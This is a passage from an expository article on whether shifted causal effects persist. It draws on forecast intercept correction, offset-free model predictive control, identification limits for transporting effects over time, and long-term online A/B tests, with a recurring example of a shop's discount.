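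| Reading of week 11 | Effect in week 11 | Week 12 | Week 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Step | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Logarithmic trend | 10 | 13.5 | 16 |
| Linear trend | 10 | 16 | 22 |

For the logarithmic trend, the extra effect n weeks into the change is c·log(n + 1). The first error gives c = 6/log 2 ≈ 8.66, so the extra effect in week 12 is 8.66 × log 3 ≈ 9.5.

A second forecast error can help distinguish an impulse, a step and a new trend. In Castle, Doornik and Hendry's procedure, the forecaster first adds an indicator for the bad period alone, which absorbs that period's error and leaves the old trend in place. The next forecast error then measures how far the new outcome is from the old trend. An error near zero suggests an impulse, one about the same size as the first suggests a step, and a larger one suggests a new trend. The forecaster then tests whether a step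 or a trend can replace the separate indicators. Castle, Doornik and Hendry warn that, in a model without a trend, corrections may improve the forecasts enough to conceal a new trend. They suggest that an agency could publish the corrected forecast and keep a record of the uncorrected one.

They checked how quickly the test detects a break by simulating 10,000 series for each size of break, with 80 observations before the trend changed. When the change in growth per period was at least 4 times the standard deviation of the noise, the first error after the break was statistically significant at the 1% level more than 90% of the time. When the change was at least twice the standard deviation, the second error was significant about as often. After four or five observations, the test easily detected a break of almost any size. With no break, it gave false alarms at close to the intended rate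 of 1%.

In the simulation, a new linear trend gave the best forecasts after a large break, even when fitted to a single observation. After a moderate break, it needed two observations. When nothing had changed, fitting a new trend made the forecasts slightly worse. But every simulated break was a permanent change of trend, so the simulation shows how soon a forecaster can notice such a change, not how often a real change is permanent.

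UK inflation from 2021 to 2024 was a harder test. Annual inflation rose from mid-2021 to a peak above 9% in late 2022, after pandemic lockdowns ended, supply chains were disrupted and Russia invaded Ukraine. Castle, Doornik and Hendry modelled the logarithm of monthly consumer prices as a trend whose slope had already changed several times since 2010. They then went through the data month by month and added a new trend after each set of large errors.

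| Large errors | New trend | Forecasts run to | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| April and May 2021 | Logarithmic | September 2021 | 0.15% |
| October and November 2021 | Linear | March 2022 | 0.40% |
| April and May 2022 | Logarithmic | September 2023 | 0.47% |
| October 2023 | Logarithmic | August 2024 | 0.43% for the last five months |

The procedure made only seven large errors in three years. Without new trends, the same model kept forecasting badly after every break. The third set of forecasts is the most striking because it reached 16 months ahead and tracked inflation through its peak and decline.

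Part of the reason is that a logarithmic trend in prices implies extra monthly inflation that fades. With the coefficient they estimated, the new trend adds about 1.2% to prices in its first month, 0.7% in its second and less than 0.15% in its twelfth. So the most successful forecast in the study did not assume that the extra inflation would stay at its latest level. Annual inflation also falls automatically once the months of fastest price rises are more than a year old, and the researchers acknowledge that the forecast fall is partly an artefact of this.

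They also made all these forecasts after the fact. They used only the data up to each forecast date, but they already knew how the surge had gone when they designed the method and chose among the types of trend. For the last break they relied on one error, which they say risks mistaking an outlier or a step for a new trend. The first three trends each ended in another break, after anywhere from a few months to about a year and a half. They write that the method works "without knowing why nor when the next failure will occur".

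No correction protects a forecast against a break that comes after it is made. *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy* (Hendry and Mizon, 1999) compares an econometric model with a rule that repeats the latest change. The rule adapts to a break that came before the forecast, while the model may not. Both have the same bias when the break comes afterwards, because neither contains any information about it.

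Hendry and Mizon warn that a rule that repeats the latest change leaves out interest rates and taxes, so it implies that changing them would do nothing. If a finance minister is alarmed by the forecast and introduces a major new policy, it would make no sense to leave the forecast unchanged. They suggest using the econometric model to estimate the policy's effect and adding that to the simple rule's forecast. The econometric model may still be useful for this even if it has been forecasting badly, because whatever shifted the level of the economy may not have changed how the economy responds to policy. The shop has the same problem if it wants to try a larger discount, because the 6 it carries forward doesn't show how sales would respond.

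### Holding the gap constant in a control system

Many chemical plants use model predictive control, in which a computer repeatedly plans a sequence of actions with a model of the plant, carries out the first action, measures the result and plans again. One of the earliest versions, dynamic matrix control, deals with unexplained gaps in nearly the same way as intercept correction. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Offset-free multistep nonlinear model predictive control under plant–model mismatch*, write the rule as follows. At time k the computer finds the gap between the measured output and the model's output, and adds it to every prediction up to the planning horizon P:

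gap(k) = measured(k) − model(k)
prediction(k + i) = model(k + i) + gap(k), for i = 1, …, P

A heated room shows why this works. It is 0 °C outside, the target is 20 °C, and according to the model each unit of heat makes the room 2 degrees warmer, so the controller supplies 10 units. Then someone opens a window, which lowers the temperature by 4 degrees. Once the temperature settles, the thermometer reads 16. The gap between the reading and the model's prediction is −4, so the controller solves 2u − 4 = 20 for the heat u and supplies 12 units. The room returns to 20, although the gap is still −4 because the model leaves out the window.

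The rule can also make up for a wrong model. If the window is shut but each unit of heat really adds only 1.5 degrees, the hourly readings are 15, 18.75 and 19.7, and they keep approaching 20. The room can settle only at the target temperature. Once it has settled, the corrected prediction equals the measured temperature, so if that temperature were not the target, the controller would change the heat again.

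This argument holds only if the disturbance is constant. Suppose the temperature outside starts to fall by half a degree an hour. Each hour the controller corrects the gap it has just measured, but by the next reading a new half-degree gap has opened, so the room is always half a degree too cold. And when someone closes the window, 12 units of heat take the room to 24 degrees before the controller detects the change at its next reading.

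Such an error lasts only as long as the controller takes to measure and respond. The simulated controller that Tian and colleagues tested took a reading every 18 seconds. Economists forecasting two years ahead, or a shop that has fixed its promotions for a month, can't correct their errors nearly as fast.

Frequent readings bring a different problem, because most disturbances take time to show their full effect. An open window changes the flow of heat, and the temperature follows gradually. Suppose the controller now takes a reading every minute, and the window's effect, which will eventually reach 4 degrees, covers a fifth of the remaining distance each minute. The gap is then −0.8 after one minute, −1.4 after two, −2.0 after three and −3.6 after ten. Each time, the controller plans as if the current gap were final, so it keeps adding too little heat. Lundström, Lee and colleagues (1995)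 identify this weakness in *Limitations of dynamic matrix control*. The method treats the gap as a step in the output itself, and it can perform poorly when the disturbance affects the plant's inputs.

A constant gap can even leave a permanent error, depending on how the model makes its predictions. In the versions Tian and colleagues examine, the model starts from the latest measurement and feeds each prediction into the next. Suppose the room has settled at 20, but the model computes each temperature as half the previous one plus 8. Starting from 20, it predicts 18, 17 and 16.5. The gap between the measured 20 and the predicted 18 is 2, so the controller adds 2 to every prediction and gets 20, 19 and 18.5. It then adds heat to prevent a fall that would not have happened, and the room settles away from its target.

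Tian and colleagues instead add the gap at every step, before the model makes its next prediction, which gives 20 each time. They compared the methods on a simulated chemical reactor, using an imperfect model and a target of 114.2 °C. After the first 18 minutes, the typical error was about 2 degrees with the constant gap and about 0.1 with their method.

### Modelling the disturbance

A more general remedy is to include the disturbance in the model and say where it enters. Pannocchia, in *Offset-free tracking MPC* (MPC stands for model predictive control), sets out the usual form. Let x be the state of the plant, u the control action, y the measured output and d the unknown disturbance, with a plus sign marking the next period's value:

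x⁺ = Ax + Bu + B_d·d
d⁺ = d
y = Cx + C_d·d

The matrices A, B and C describe the plant, while B_d and C_d determine how the disturbance acts on the state and on the measurement. Dynamic matrix control is the case in which B_d is zero, so the disturbance only shifts the output. For the open window, the engineer would instead model the disturbance as acting on the state. The model then includes the room's slow response, so a drop of 0.8 degrees in the first minute implies an eventual drop of 4. If the thermometer is accurate, the controller can immediately plan for the full 4 degrees.

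The middle equation, d⁺ = d, is the persistence assumption again. The remedy keeps this assumption but applies it to the cause, so the effect on the output can still grow or shrink. This would also have helped the shop in the case where only desktop visitors responded to the shortage. If the cause rises or falls at a steady rate, the engineer can add a slope to the disturbance and assume that the slope, rather than the disturbance, stays constant.

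Muske and Badgwell (2002) and Pannocchia and Rawlings (2003) worked out when such a model removes steady error. *Offset-free MPC explained*, by Pannocchia, Gabiccini and Artoni, summarizes the main results. It must be possible to estimate the disturbances from the measurements, so the model can have at most as many disturbances as measured outputs. With a single thermometer, for example, an engineer cannot estimate separate disturbances for an open window and a weak heater. For linear models, a stable estimator with exactly as many disturbances as outputs removes the steady error if the system settles and the target is within reach.

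The controller revises its estimate of d whenever a prediction is wrong. If the whole system has settled, the estimate has stopped changing, so the predictions must be correct. The controller has chosen its action so that the predicted output equals the target, and therefore the real output equals the target too.

The proof assumes that the system has settled. Kuntz and Rawlings (2024) write in *Offset-free model predictive control* that, for more than twenty years, researchers in the field mostly assumed that the system would settle instead of proving it. Kuntz and Rawlings prove stability for a class of nonlinear controllers when the model is close enough to the real plant. If the disturbance eventually stops changing, their controller reaches its target exactly. If the disturbance keeps changing, an error remains, and its size depends on how much the disturbance changes from one period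 to the next.

An engineer can make the same assumption without writing down any disturbance, by using a model that predicts changes in the output from changes in the control action. A constant disturbance cancels out of such a model because it is the same in both periods. Pannocchia proves that the usual version of this method is a special case of the disturbance model. In economics, Castle, Clements and Hendry similarly show that taking differences of an estimated model gives the same one-step forecast as adding the model's last error to its forecast. In both fields, a designer who works only with changes may be carrying an unexplained shift forward without having decided to.

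The engineer still has to choose how much of each prediction error to treat as disturbance. Pannocchia simulated a plant with two inputs, two outputs, noisy measurements and disturbances that changed over time. He scored each controller on its tracking errors and on how much it moved the inputs, with lower scores being better. A controller with no disturbance model scored 1.356 and never settled on its target. One that attributed each error entirely to disturbance scored 1.017, but its inputs were jerky because it also responded to noise. One that revised its disturbance estimate more gradually scored 0.934.

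## Can past data show that a shifted effect will stay shifted?

Intercept corrections and disturbance models assume persistence without offering evidence for it. The shop's weekly test is randomised and large, but in week 11 it measures only the discount's effect on that week's visitors under that week's conditions. A larger test would only measure the same effect more precisely. To infer the effect in week 14, the shop has to settle whether that effect is identified, meaning that the shop's data and the assumptions it is willing to state together determine the effect uniquely.

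Parikh and colleagues prove that past data alone can't show that a shifted effect will stay shifted. Suppose a description of how sales behave fits the shop's records up to week 11. If we change only what people offered the discount would buy in week 14, by adding c sales per 100 visitors, the description fits the records equally well, but the effect in week 14 is c higher. Since c can be any number, the records are compatible with any effect in week 14. Tests of other offers don't help, even if the shop runs them in both weeks, unless the shop assumes some link between those offers and the discount.

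The one exception is when the shop has week 14's sales both with and without the discount, but those sales can't inform a forecast made in week 11 because they haven't happened yet.

### Assuming that change is slow

Effects often change little from one week to the next, so the shop might try to narrow the range by assuming that sales per 100 visitors change by at most L each week, both with the discount and without it. Parikh and colleagues show that this limit still leaves a range at least 2LΔ wide, where Δ is the time from the target date to the nearest date with data on either option. Sales with the discount could rise or fall by L a week without breaking the limit or contradicting a record. If full-price sales move the opposite way at the same time, the width doubles to 4LΔ.

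The limit L must be at least 3, because the effect rose by 6 in week 11 and is the difference between two averages that can each move by at most L a week. With L = 3, the effect could be anywhere from 4 to 16 in week 12, and anywhere from −8 to 28 in week 14. So a limit loose enough to allow the jump also allows the effect to drop straight back to 4. The shop could assume a tighter limit from now on, but that would mean assuming the effect will be steadier after the jump than during it, which is most of what the shop wanted to show.

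The random walk and the constant hazard gave definite forecasts earlier because each fills this gap with an assumption about how effects change over time. Parikh and colleagues describe a similar option from meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of studies. An analyst can assume that effects drift along a straight line, with some random variation around it, and use that line to forecast the effect at a date with no experiment. The forecast can be no better than the analyst's knowledge of how effects drift, and Parikh and colleagues recommend the method to people who have credible knowledge of that drift but no experiments at the target date.

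### Conditions that keep changing

Researchers who carry a trial's result from one city to another can usually survey the second city and adjust for the differences they find, but they can't survey the future. Forastiere, Li and Baccini (2024) argue in *Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions* that this makes it harder to carry an effect to a later time than to another place. The difficulty comes from time-varying effect modifiers, which are contexts that change over time and alter the effect. A forecaster has to assume how both the recorded and the unrecorded ones will develop. For the shop, even the explained part of week 14's effect therefore depends on a forecast of how many visitors will be on phones.

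Forastiere and colleagues' main example is COVID-19. Suppose a government has estimated how many deaths its restrictions prevented in spring 2020 and wants to know what the same restrictions would achieve later in the epidemic. By then, more people may be keeping their distance voluntarily, and the number of infections will be different. According to the paper, policymakers usually assume, informally and often implicitly, that everything will stay the same, including people's behaviour and other policies in force.

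An intervention can also change the conditions that its own effect depends on. Restrictions reduce infections, and the number of infections affects what the next round of restrictions can do. Forastiere and colleagues note that the simulation models commonly used for such projections do not allow for this feedback. The same could happen at the shop if customers stock up during a discount and then need less the week after. The extra effect would shrink even if the rival's shelves stayed empty, as it does when customers respond to an offer mainly because it is new.

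### Borrowing the change from another experiment

Parikh and colleagues get around their own negative result by assuming that time acts on every treatment in the same way. In the simplest version, the average outcome under treatment a, for people with characteristics x, is a product:

average outcome = θ_a(x) · Λ(t)

Here θ_a(x) depends on the treatment and the person, while Λ(t) is a temporal factor that all treatments share. The effect of any treatment then grows or shrinks in proportion to Λ:

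effect at the target date = effect at the source date × Λ(target) / Λ(source)

The shop can now learn the ratio from another offer, such as free delivery. Suppose it stops testing the discount after week 11 but tests free delivery in weeks 11 and 14. Free delivery adds 5 sales per 100 visitors in week 11 and 2 in week 14. The ratio is 2/5 = 0.4, so the estimated effect of the discount in week 14 is 10 × 0.4 = 4. Parikh and colleagues call this the replicated-trials strategy because it requires the same comparison at both dates.

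Their common-arm strategy needs only one group that appears at both dates, such as visitors who pay full price. If those visitors buy 20 items per 100 in week 11 and 8 in week 14, the ratio is again 0.4. An average is less noisy than a difference between two averages. In simulations that met all the assumptions, this strategy's typical error was about half that of replicated trials.

The common-arm strategy gives extra precision, but it assumes that the temporal factor depends only on when the outcome is measured, so it doesn't allow for an effect that fades with time since treatment. Its estimate can also be wrong when a change adds to sales instead of multiplying them. Suppose the shortage continues and week 14 includes payday, which raises full-price sales from 20 to 30 and discounted sales by the same 10. The discount's effect is still 10, but the common-arm ratio is 1.5, so the estimate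 is 15. Replicated trials would give the right answer because the extra buyers cancel out of the free-delivery comparison.

In simulations where effects faded with time since treatment, the common-arm estimates were off by about 0.05 regardless of how much data they used. With 600 people, the 95% intervals contained the true effect about 90% of the time. With 4,800 people, they contained it only 80 to 83% of the time, because they had narrowed around the wrong value. When each treatment followed its own seasonal pattern, intervals based on the control group never contained the true effect.

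Replicated trials did well in all these simulations, but the test was easy because the repeated trials compared the same two treatments as the trial whose result Parikh and colleagues wanted to transport. The simulated data therefore already included a direct measurement at the target date. Borrowing the ratio from a different treatment, as the shop does with free delivery, is harder. Also, if the shop tests free delivery only in weeks when it expects the offer to be popular, the ratio will partly reflect its choice of weeks.

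### How wrong the shared factor can be

Data from a single pair of dates cannot show whether treatments really share a temporal factor. Parikh and colleagues therefore ask how badly the assumption could fail before the conclusion changes. Let γ be the largest amount by which any average outcome departs from the product formula. For replicated trials with one shared factor, the error is, to a first approximation, at most

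2γ · (1 + ρ) · (1 + target effect / anchor effect)

where ρ is the temporal ratio and the anchor is the repeated experiment, with both effects taken at the source date. For the shop, ρ is 0.4 and the discount's effect in week 11 was twice that of free delivery, so the bound is 2γ × 1.4 × 3 = 8.4γ.

The breakdown frontier is the interval around the estimate, plotted for each value of γ, and the breakdown value is the γ at which the interval first includes zero. Ignoring chance error, the breakdown value for the shop's estimate of 4 is 4/8.4, or about 0.48. But the shop cares more about whether the effect is above 7, and the interval reaches 7 at γ = 3/8.4, or about 0.36. Full-price sales fell by 12 per 100 visitors between the two weeks. A departure of 0.36 from a perfectly shared pattern is small compared with that fall, so the shop should not be very sure that the discount has stopped paying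 for itself.

The method also needs an experiment at the target date. Parikh and colleagues write that it "interpolates rather than extrapolates". In week 14, the shop could use the free-delivery test to infer that the extra effect has probably gone, even though the shop no longer tests the discount. In week 11, the shop can't use the method yet, because one of the two numbers in the ratio comes from an experiment that hasn't been run.

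### Headline tests at Upworthy

Parikh and colleagues tried both strategies on the Upworthy Research Archive, which holds 32,487 randomised headline tests that the website Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015. Each test showed visitors different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. No two tests used the same headlines, so the researchers sorted headlines by meaning into 50 groups and treated each group as one treatment. They left out tests from the second half of 2013 because a technical fault had interfered with random assignment.

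Although the archive is large, the study transported the results of only two tests. In Trial A, from February 2014, one group of headlines had a click rate 1.25 percentage points higher than another. In Trial B, from January 2014, the first group's rate was 0.82 points lower. The study estimated what each difference would have been in the other months of 2014 and compared the estimates with a benchmark built from all the tests of the same two groups in each month.

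| | Trial A, replicated trials | Trial A, common arm | Trial B, replicated trials | Trial B, common arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the benchmark | 0.97 | −0.12 | −0.87 | 0.26 |
| Typical error, in points | 0.27 | 1.05 | 1.34 | 0.81 |
| Breakdown value, in points | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.08 |

Replicated trials followed the benchmark closely in Trial A and moved against it in Trial B. The close match in Trial A is poor evidence that one treatment's history can stand in for another's, because the ratios and the benchmark both came from other tests of the same two groups of headlines. The benchmark for Trial B is also shaky. The researchers multiplied it by about 12 to make it agree with the original test in the starting month, which multiplied its chance errors too.

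The common-arm estimates stayed close to the original effect all year, so their errors show how well the persistence assumption would have worked. In Trial A, the benchmark changed sign in some months, and the nearly constant estimates had a typical error of 1.05 points, almost as large as the original effect of 1.25. In Trial B, a nearly constant estimate had a smaller error than the alternative. Two tests are too few to tell which result is more typical.

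Every breakdown value in the table is smaller than 0.22 points, the typical month-to-month change in click rates for a given group of headlines. Parikh and colleagues conclude that ordinary monthly drift could overturn every one of these results if it affected treatments differently. The common arm has larger breakdown values because its intervals are narrower, so the larger values are not evidence that its assumptions are safer.

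### What an unexplained remainder can contain

Analyzing past data is easier than forecasting, and it can at least show how much of a change the recorded variables explain. Benz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Understanding Causal Effects that Vary by Treatment Initiation*, developed a way to do this with health records. For every pair of months, they estimate how treatment in one month would have affected the other month's patients. If the estimated effect on the same patients differs between treatment months, a change in the recorded patient mix cannot explain the difference.

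The shop can do the same with visitors and weeks. In the earlier case, the shortage adds 9 sales per 100 desktop visitors and none among phone users. Two thirds of visitors use desktops in week 10, before the shortage, and two thirds use phones in week 14, during it.

| | Week 10's conditions | Week 14's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Week 10's visitors | 4 | 10 |
| Week 14's visitors | 3 | 6 |

The actual effects are 4 in week 10 and 6 in week 14. For each, Benz and colleagues compare the squared difference from changing the conditions while keeping the people with the squared difference from changing the people while keeping the conditions. For week 10 these are (4 − 10)² = 36 and (4 − 3)² = 1, so conditions account for 36/(36 + 1) of the variation, or 0.97. For week 14 they are (6 − 3)² = 9 and (6 − 10)² = 16, so the share is 9/(9 + 16), or 0.36. The average, 0.67, is the share of variation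 that visitor mix does not explain. The shares differ so much between the two weeks because the mix of devices matters much more during the shortage.

Benz and colleagues applied the method to weight-loss surgery at the US health provider Kaiser Permanente, comparing 17,596 patients who had surgery between 2005 and 2011 with 763,016 who did not. They treated each of the 84 months as a separate trial. Surgery in January 2005 lowered weight three years later by an estimated 27.4% of starting weight, relative to no surgery. For December 2011, the estimate was 18.3%. A standard analysis that assumed a constant effect gave 19.8% for the whole period. Patient mix left between 68% and 78% of the variation unexplained, so one possible explanation is that surgeons were getting worse results.

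Much of the decline probably came from a change in which operation patients had. "Surgery" covered both gastric bypass and sleeve gastrectomy, and the simpler sleeve operation became more common over the period. Over three years, bypass lowered weight by about 23.1% and the sleeve by about 16.3%. Even if neither operation's effect had changed, moving seven in ten patients from bypass to sleeve would have lowered the combined effect from 23.1% to 18.3%. The sleeve's three-year effect showed no trend. The effect of bypass did fall, from 28.3% to 23.0%, but nearly all of that drop happened in the first 20 months, before the study had any sleeve patients.

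The remainder can also include changes unrelated to surgery. The effect is the difference between surgery and the usual care at the time, so a better weight-loss drug would reduce it even if surgery worked as well as before. Benz and colleagues think this mattered little before 2015 but would matter a lot now that GLP-1 drugs are widespread. Patients also chose whether to have surgery, whereas the shop's test assigned visitors at random. If unrecorded differences between patients who chose surgery and those who did not changed over the years, the resulting bias would look like a change in the effect. An error in the statistical model could do the same.

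A large unexplained share doesn't imply a large change, either. For the sleeve operation compared with no surgery, the unexplained share was above 0.97, but the best summary of the three-year effect was a constant. The effect varied very little, and patient mix explained almost none of that variation.

These possible causes have different implications for later patients. A switch from one operation to another stops lowering the combined effect once it is complete, a new drug may reduce the effect permanently, and a modelling error is no guide to later patients. Someone who carried the remainder forward from 2011 as a single number would have treated all these causes alike. Recording which operation each patient had explains part of the previously unexplained change, but forecasting the effect then requires predicting how many patients will choose each operation.

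### Does the size of a shift follow a rule?

The size of the unexplained part of a change may still be predictable. *Beyond Reweighting* examines this using two large replication projects, in which many sites tested the same hypotheses. The data cover 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For pairs of sites, the researchers measured how much the recorded variables differed and how much of the difference in results remained after adjusting for those variables.

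The shift that remained after adjusting for recorded variables was often too large to ignore. On a standardised scale, however, it was mostly no larger than the shift in the recorded variables themselves. The researchers therefore used a new site's recorded variables to build intervals for its result, allowing for an unexplained shift up to about as large as the recorded one. In most cases, the intervals reached their intended coverage of 95%. The researchers' proposed explanation is that differences between sites arise at random and so disturb recorded and unrecorded variables to a similar degree.

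All of these comparisons are between sites, and none follows a site over time, so the pattern can't be assumed to hold from week to week. If it did, little change in the recorded variables since week 11 would mean that the effect had probably changed little too, which would support the persistence assumption. But the effect rose from 4 in week 10 to 10 in week 11 while the recorded variables stayed the same. If the mix of devices is still the same in week 14, the same reasoning implies that week 14's effect is close to both 4 and 10, which is impossible. Random differences could explain the pattern between sites, whereas a rival's stockout is a single large disturbance to something the shop does not record.

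Even a version of the rule that held across weeks would only set an upper limit on the size of the unexplained shift. That limit would always allow a shift of zero, so it could never rule out a return to normal.

To learn how long shifts last, the shop would need records of earlier ones, including how they ended. Suppose it had ten years of data with 20 unexplained jumps like the one in week 11, and 12 of them were still there three weeks later. It could then estimate a 60% chance that the current shift will last until week 14. If the alternative is a return to 4, the mean forecast is 4 + 6 × 0.6 = 7.6, just enough to justify the discount. This calculation still assumes that the new shift resembles the old ones, but the shop can partly check that by testing whether the first ten shifts would have predicted how long the next ten lasted.

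## How long do measured effects last in practice?

Companies that run online experiments, often called A/B tests, have the kind of records the shop lacks. They give a changed product to a randomly chosen group of users and compare that group day by day with the users who keep the old one. Most tests stop within a few weeks, even though the companies care about results months or years away. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report that the most common practice is to extrapolate from the short test. A few tests have run long enough to check how well that works.

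Most of these tests follow a new feature from its launch, whereas the shop had been testing its discount for ten weeks before the effect jumped. These tests are therefore better evidence of how effects change as a feature ages than of how long a rival's shortage lasts.

### Effects that fade and effects that build up

The effect of a new feature often changes as people get used to it. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a novelty effect, in which people's interest in something new wears off, and a primacy effect, in which people use a feature more as they adopt it. A short test overstates the lasting value of a feature with a novelty effect because it covers only the period of greatest interest. When there is a primacy effect, a short test ends before people have adjusted, so a weak early response can look permanent.

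In one test, Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button on its msn.com page with a button that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28% and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%, but the extra clicks on the button shrank rapidly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe people kept clicking because they expected to reach Outlook.com. Some apparently also tried the neighbouring button, which got 27% more clicks. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying its users.

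In another Microsoft test, a special page replaced an application's regular page the first time people opened the application after an update. Views of the regular page were down 5.1% over the first three days and 3.1% for week 1. The figures for weeks 2 and 3 were 1.5% and 1.2%, neither significant at the 5% level. This shrinkage may come mostly from averaging rather than gradual learning, because the paper's formula defines the effect as an average over all periods so far. If the whole loss came in week 1, that average would be about 1.6% after two weeks and 1.0% after three.

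Other effects grow for a long time. For 21 months from June 2014, the music service Pandora gave nearly 35 million listeners different amounts of advertising. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that people who heard more advertisements gradually listened less, and that the gap kept widening for 12 to 15 months. A 1% increase in advertising cut listening by about 0.02% at first and by 0.07% by the end. Assuming that the early effect would stay the same would have understated the long-run loss by a factor of about three. In a later Pandora experiment, reported in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, the effect on listening again took more than a year to settle, while the effect on subscriptions took less than six months.

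An effect can also drop quickly and then hold steady for a while. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) tracked people whose video feed included reminder videos. The effect on their use of the app was 12.8% in the first period reported, between 4.9% and 6.0% in the next six, and no longer statistically significant in the last two. A forecast based on the first measurement would have been more than double the effect in each of the next six periods, but one based on the second would have been nearly right for five more.

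### What the platforms report

Sigerson and colleagues based their study on a day-long workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities discussed and revised draft propositions. Most participants thought that effects rarely change sign between the short run and the long run. Microsoft had earlier looked for a test in which a significant effect in one direction became significant in the other, and could not find one.

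Changes in size are more common. When Pinterest tested badges, its number of daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. A change in how a social media platform ranks content can take about a month to reach half its long-run effect on daily users.

The participants agreed that novelty effects are common but disagreed about how much they matter. One platform ignores the first few days of every test, while some participants felt that novelty effects wouldn't typically change a decision. Both positions can be sensible, because whether a novelty effect changes the decision depends on how close the measured effect is to the break-even point. If the effect of the shop's discount faded from 10 to 8, the discount would still be worth offering, but if it faded to 6, the discount would lose money.

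The participants expected effects to change sign mainly in content quality, games that push players hard to spend money, and some pricing tests. The table shows three cases involving quality. The YouTube case and the one about Facebook's quality rules also appear in an earlier industry paper, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024).

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
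|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time had recovered by three months and rose above the comparison group |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was above the comparison group after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality rules from its ranking for a random group | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity was lower after two years |

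In each case, people probably reacted at once to what was on the screen but took much longer to decide whether the service was worth coming back to. Something similar happened when Bing deliberately made its search results worse. People put more effort into refining their searches, but gradually lost confidence and returned less often.

Netflix has compared short and long tests more systematically. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,098 changed versions of the service and uses the first 14 days of each test to predict each version's average effect over 63 days. The prediction and the 63-day measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. The predictions would never have led Netflix to launch a version that turned out to be significantly harmful.

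The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting "no statistically significant effect" at 63 days would have been right about 79% of the time. The predictions identified only 65% of the versions with a significant benefit at 63 days. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, so an effect of 9 that vanished on day 15 would still average 2 over the whole period.

### Growing exposure or changing conditions?

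If everyone in a test starts on the same day, time since launch and the calendar date advance together. If the effect then changes, the cause could be people's growing exposure to the feature or something outside the test.

A weekly cycle can look like a novelty effect, which fades as users tire of a feature. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2018) describes a LinkedIn program that looks for novelty effects by fitting a curve to the first week's daily results. The curve can fall steeply and then level off, and the program flags the test if the curve fits well and the highest and lowest days differ significantly. Suppose a feature's effect is always 8 on Saturdays, 6 on Sundays and 4 on weekdays. If it launches on a Saturday, the first week's results are 8, 6, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 4. With the paper's example settings, the curve explains 94% of the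 variation, well above the suggested threshold of 80%, so the program would flag the test if the difference between 8 and 4 were significant. But users haven't tired of the feature, and the effect will be 8 again the next Saturday.

Sadeghi and colleagues estimate the effect of exposure from an ordinary test by comparing how the two groups have changed since the first period:

change due to exposure = (T_t − T_1) − (C_t − C_1)

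Here T_t and C_t are the average outcomes in period t with and without the new feature. The subtraction removes anything that raises both averages equally, such as payday, but it doesn't remove outside conditions that change the effect itself. Suppose the shop keeps each customer in the same group throughout. Between weeks 1 and 11, sales per 100 customers rise from 24 to 30 with the discount and stay at 20 without it. The formula counts all 6 extra sales as an effect of exposure, although the rival's shortage caused them.

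In 2015, Google researchers published a design that avoids this mistake by giving the feature to new groups at later dates. On each date, the analyst compares people who have had the feature for some time with people who have just received it. Both groups face the same outside conditions that day, so any difference between them must come from how long they have had the feature. In week 11, customers who have had the discount since week 1 and customers who have just received it would both buy 30 items per 100. The difference is 0, so the shop can rule out longer exposure as the cause of the jump and look for an outside cause.

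The Google design has a drawback, because it splits users into many small groups. Sadeghi and colleagues simulated a 14-day test in which the effect decayed at a rate of 0.33 a day. Their own method gave an average estimate of 0.34 with a standard error of 0.05, while the Google design gave 0.58 with a standard error of 2.1. But the simulated effect depended only on exposure, so the simulation could not reveal their method's weakness. They argue that outside conditions rarely change an effect enough to matter.

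*Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) extends the Google design by comparing every available pair of older and newer groups and weighting the more precise comparisons more heavily. In simulations based on two weeks of clicks from 41,768 people, this halved the width of the confidence intervals. The average error in the estimated long-run effect fell only from 0.15 to 0.13, probably because estimating that effect still requires extending a fitted curve beyond the data.

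They also simulated a company that inserts advertisements between streams. The advertisements drove people away, so the total number of clicks the company could expect went down. The change looks harmless when measured by extra clicks per active user, which dropped from 0.32 in the first week to almost nothing in the long run.

A measured effect can even fade when neither people nor conditions have changed. LinkedIn counts people from the day they first encounter a feature, and keeps counting them on days when they don't. Suppose a prompt doubles the number of invitations people send on days when they see it, and does nothing on other days. If people see it one day in five and would otherwise send the same number of invitations every day, Chen and colleagues' formula gives a cumulative effect of 100% after one day and 25% after a week, approaching 20%. The cumulative effect shrinks because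 the average includes more and more days without the prompt, which still doubles invitations on the days people see it.

### Forecasting from the first few weeks

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared ways of predicting later effects in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, using two long tests on the Chinese platform WeChat. Their method estimates how people's behaviour in one week depends on their behaviour in earlier weeks, using five measures such as the number of days they search. It predicts each group's behaviour for the next week, uses that prediction to predict the week after, and so on. The forecast effect is the difference between the two groups' predictions. As a baseline, they assumed that the average effect so far would continue, which they describe as common practice in industry.

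The first test added shortcuts to recently used apps and involved 1.3 million people for seven weeks. The effect on how often people searched rose sharply for two weeks and then levelled off. The second test showed trending topics in the search box and involved 3.6 million people for 20 weeks. Its effect fluctuated without a clear trend for seven weeks and began to decline after week 8, so a seven-week test would have shown hardly any sign of the decline. WeChat never launched the feature.

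| Test and weeks of data used | Bias, new method | Bias, constant effect | Mean squared error, new method | Mean squared error, constant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
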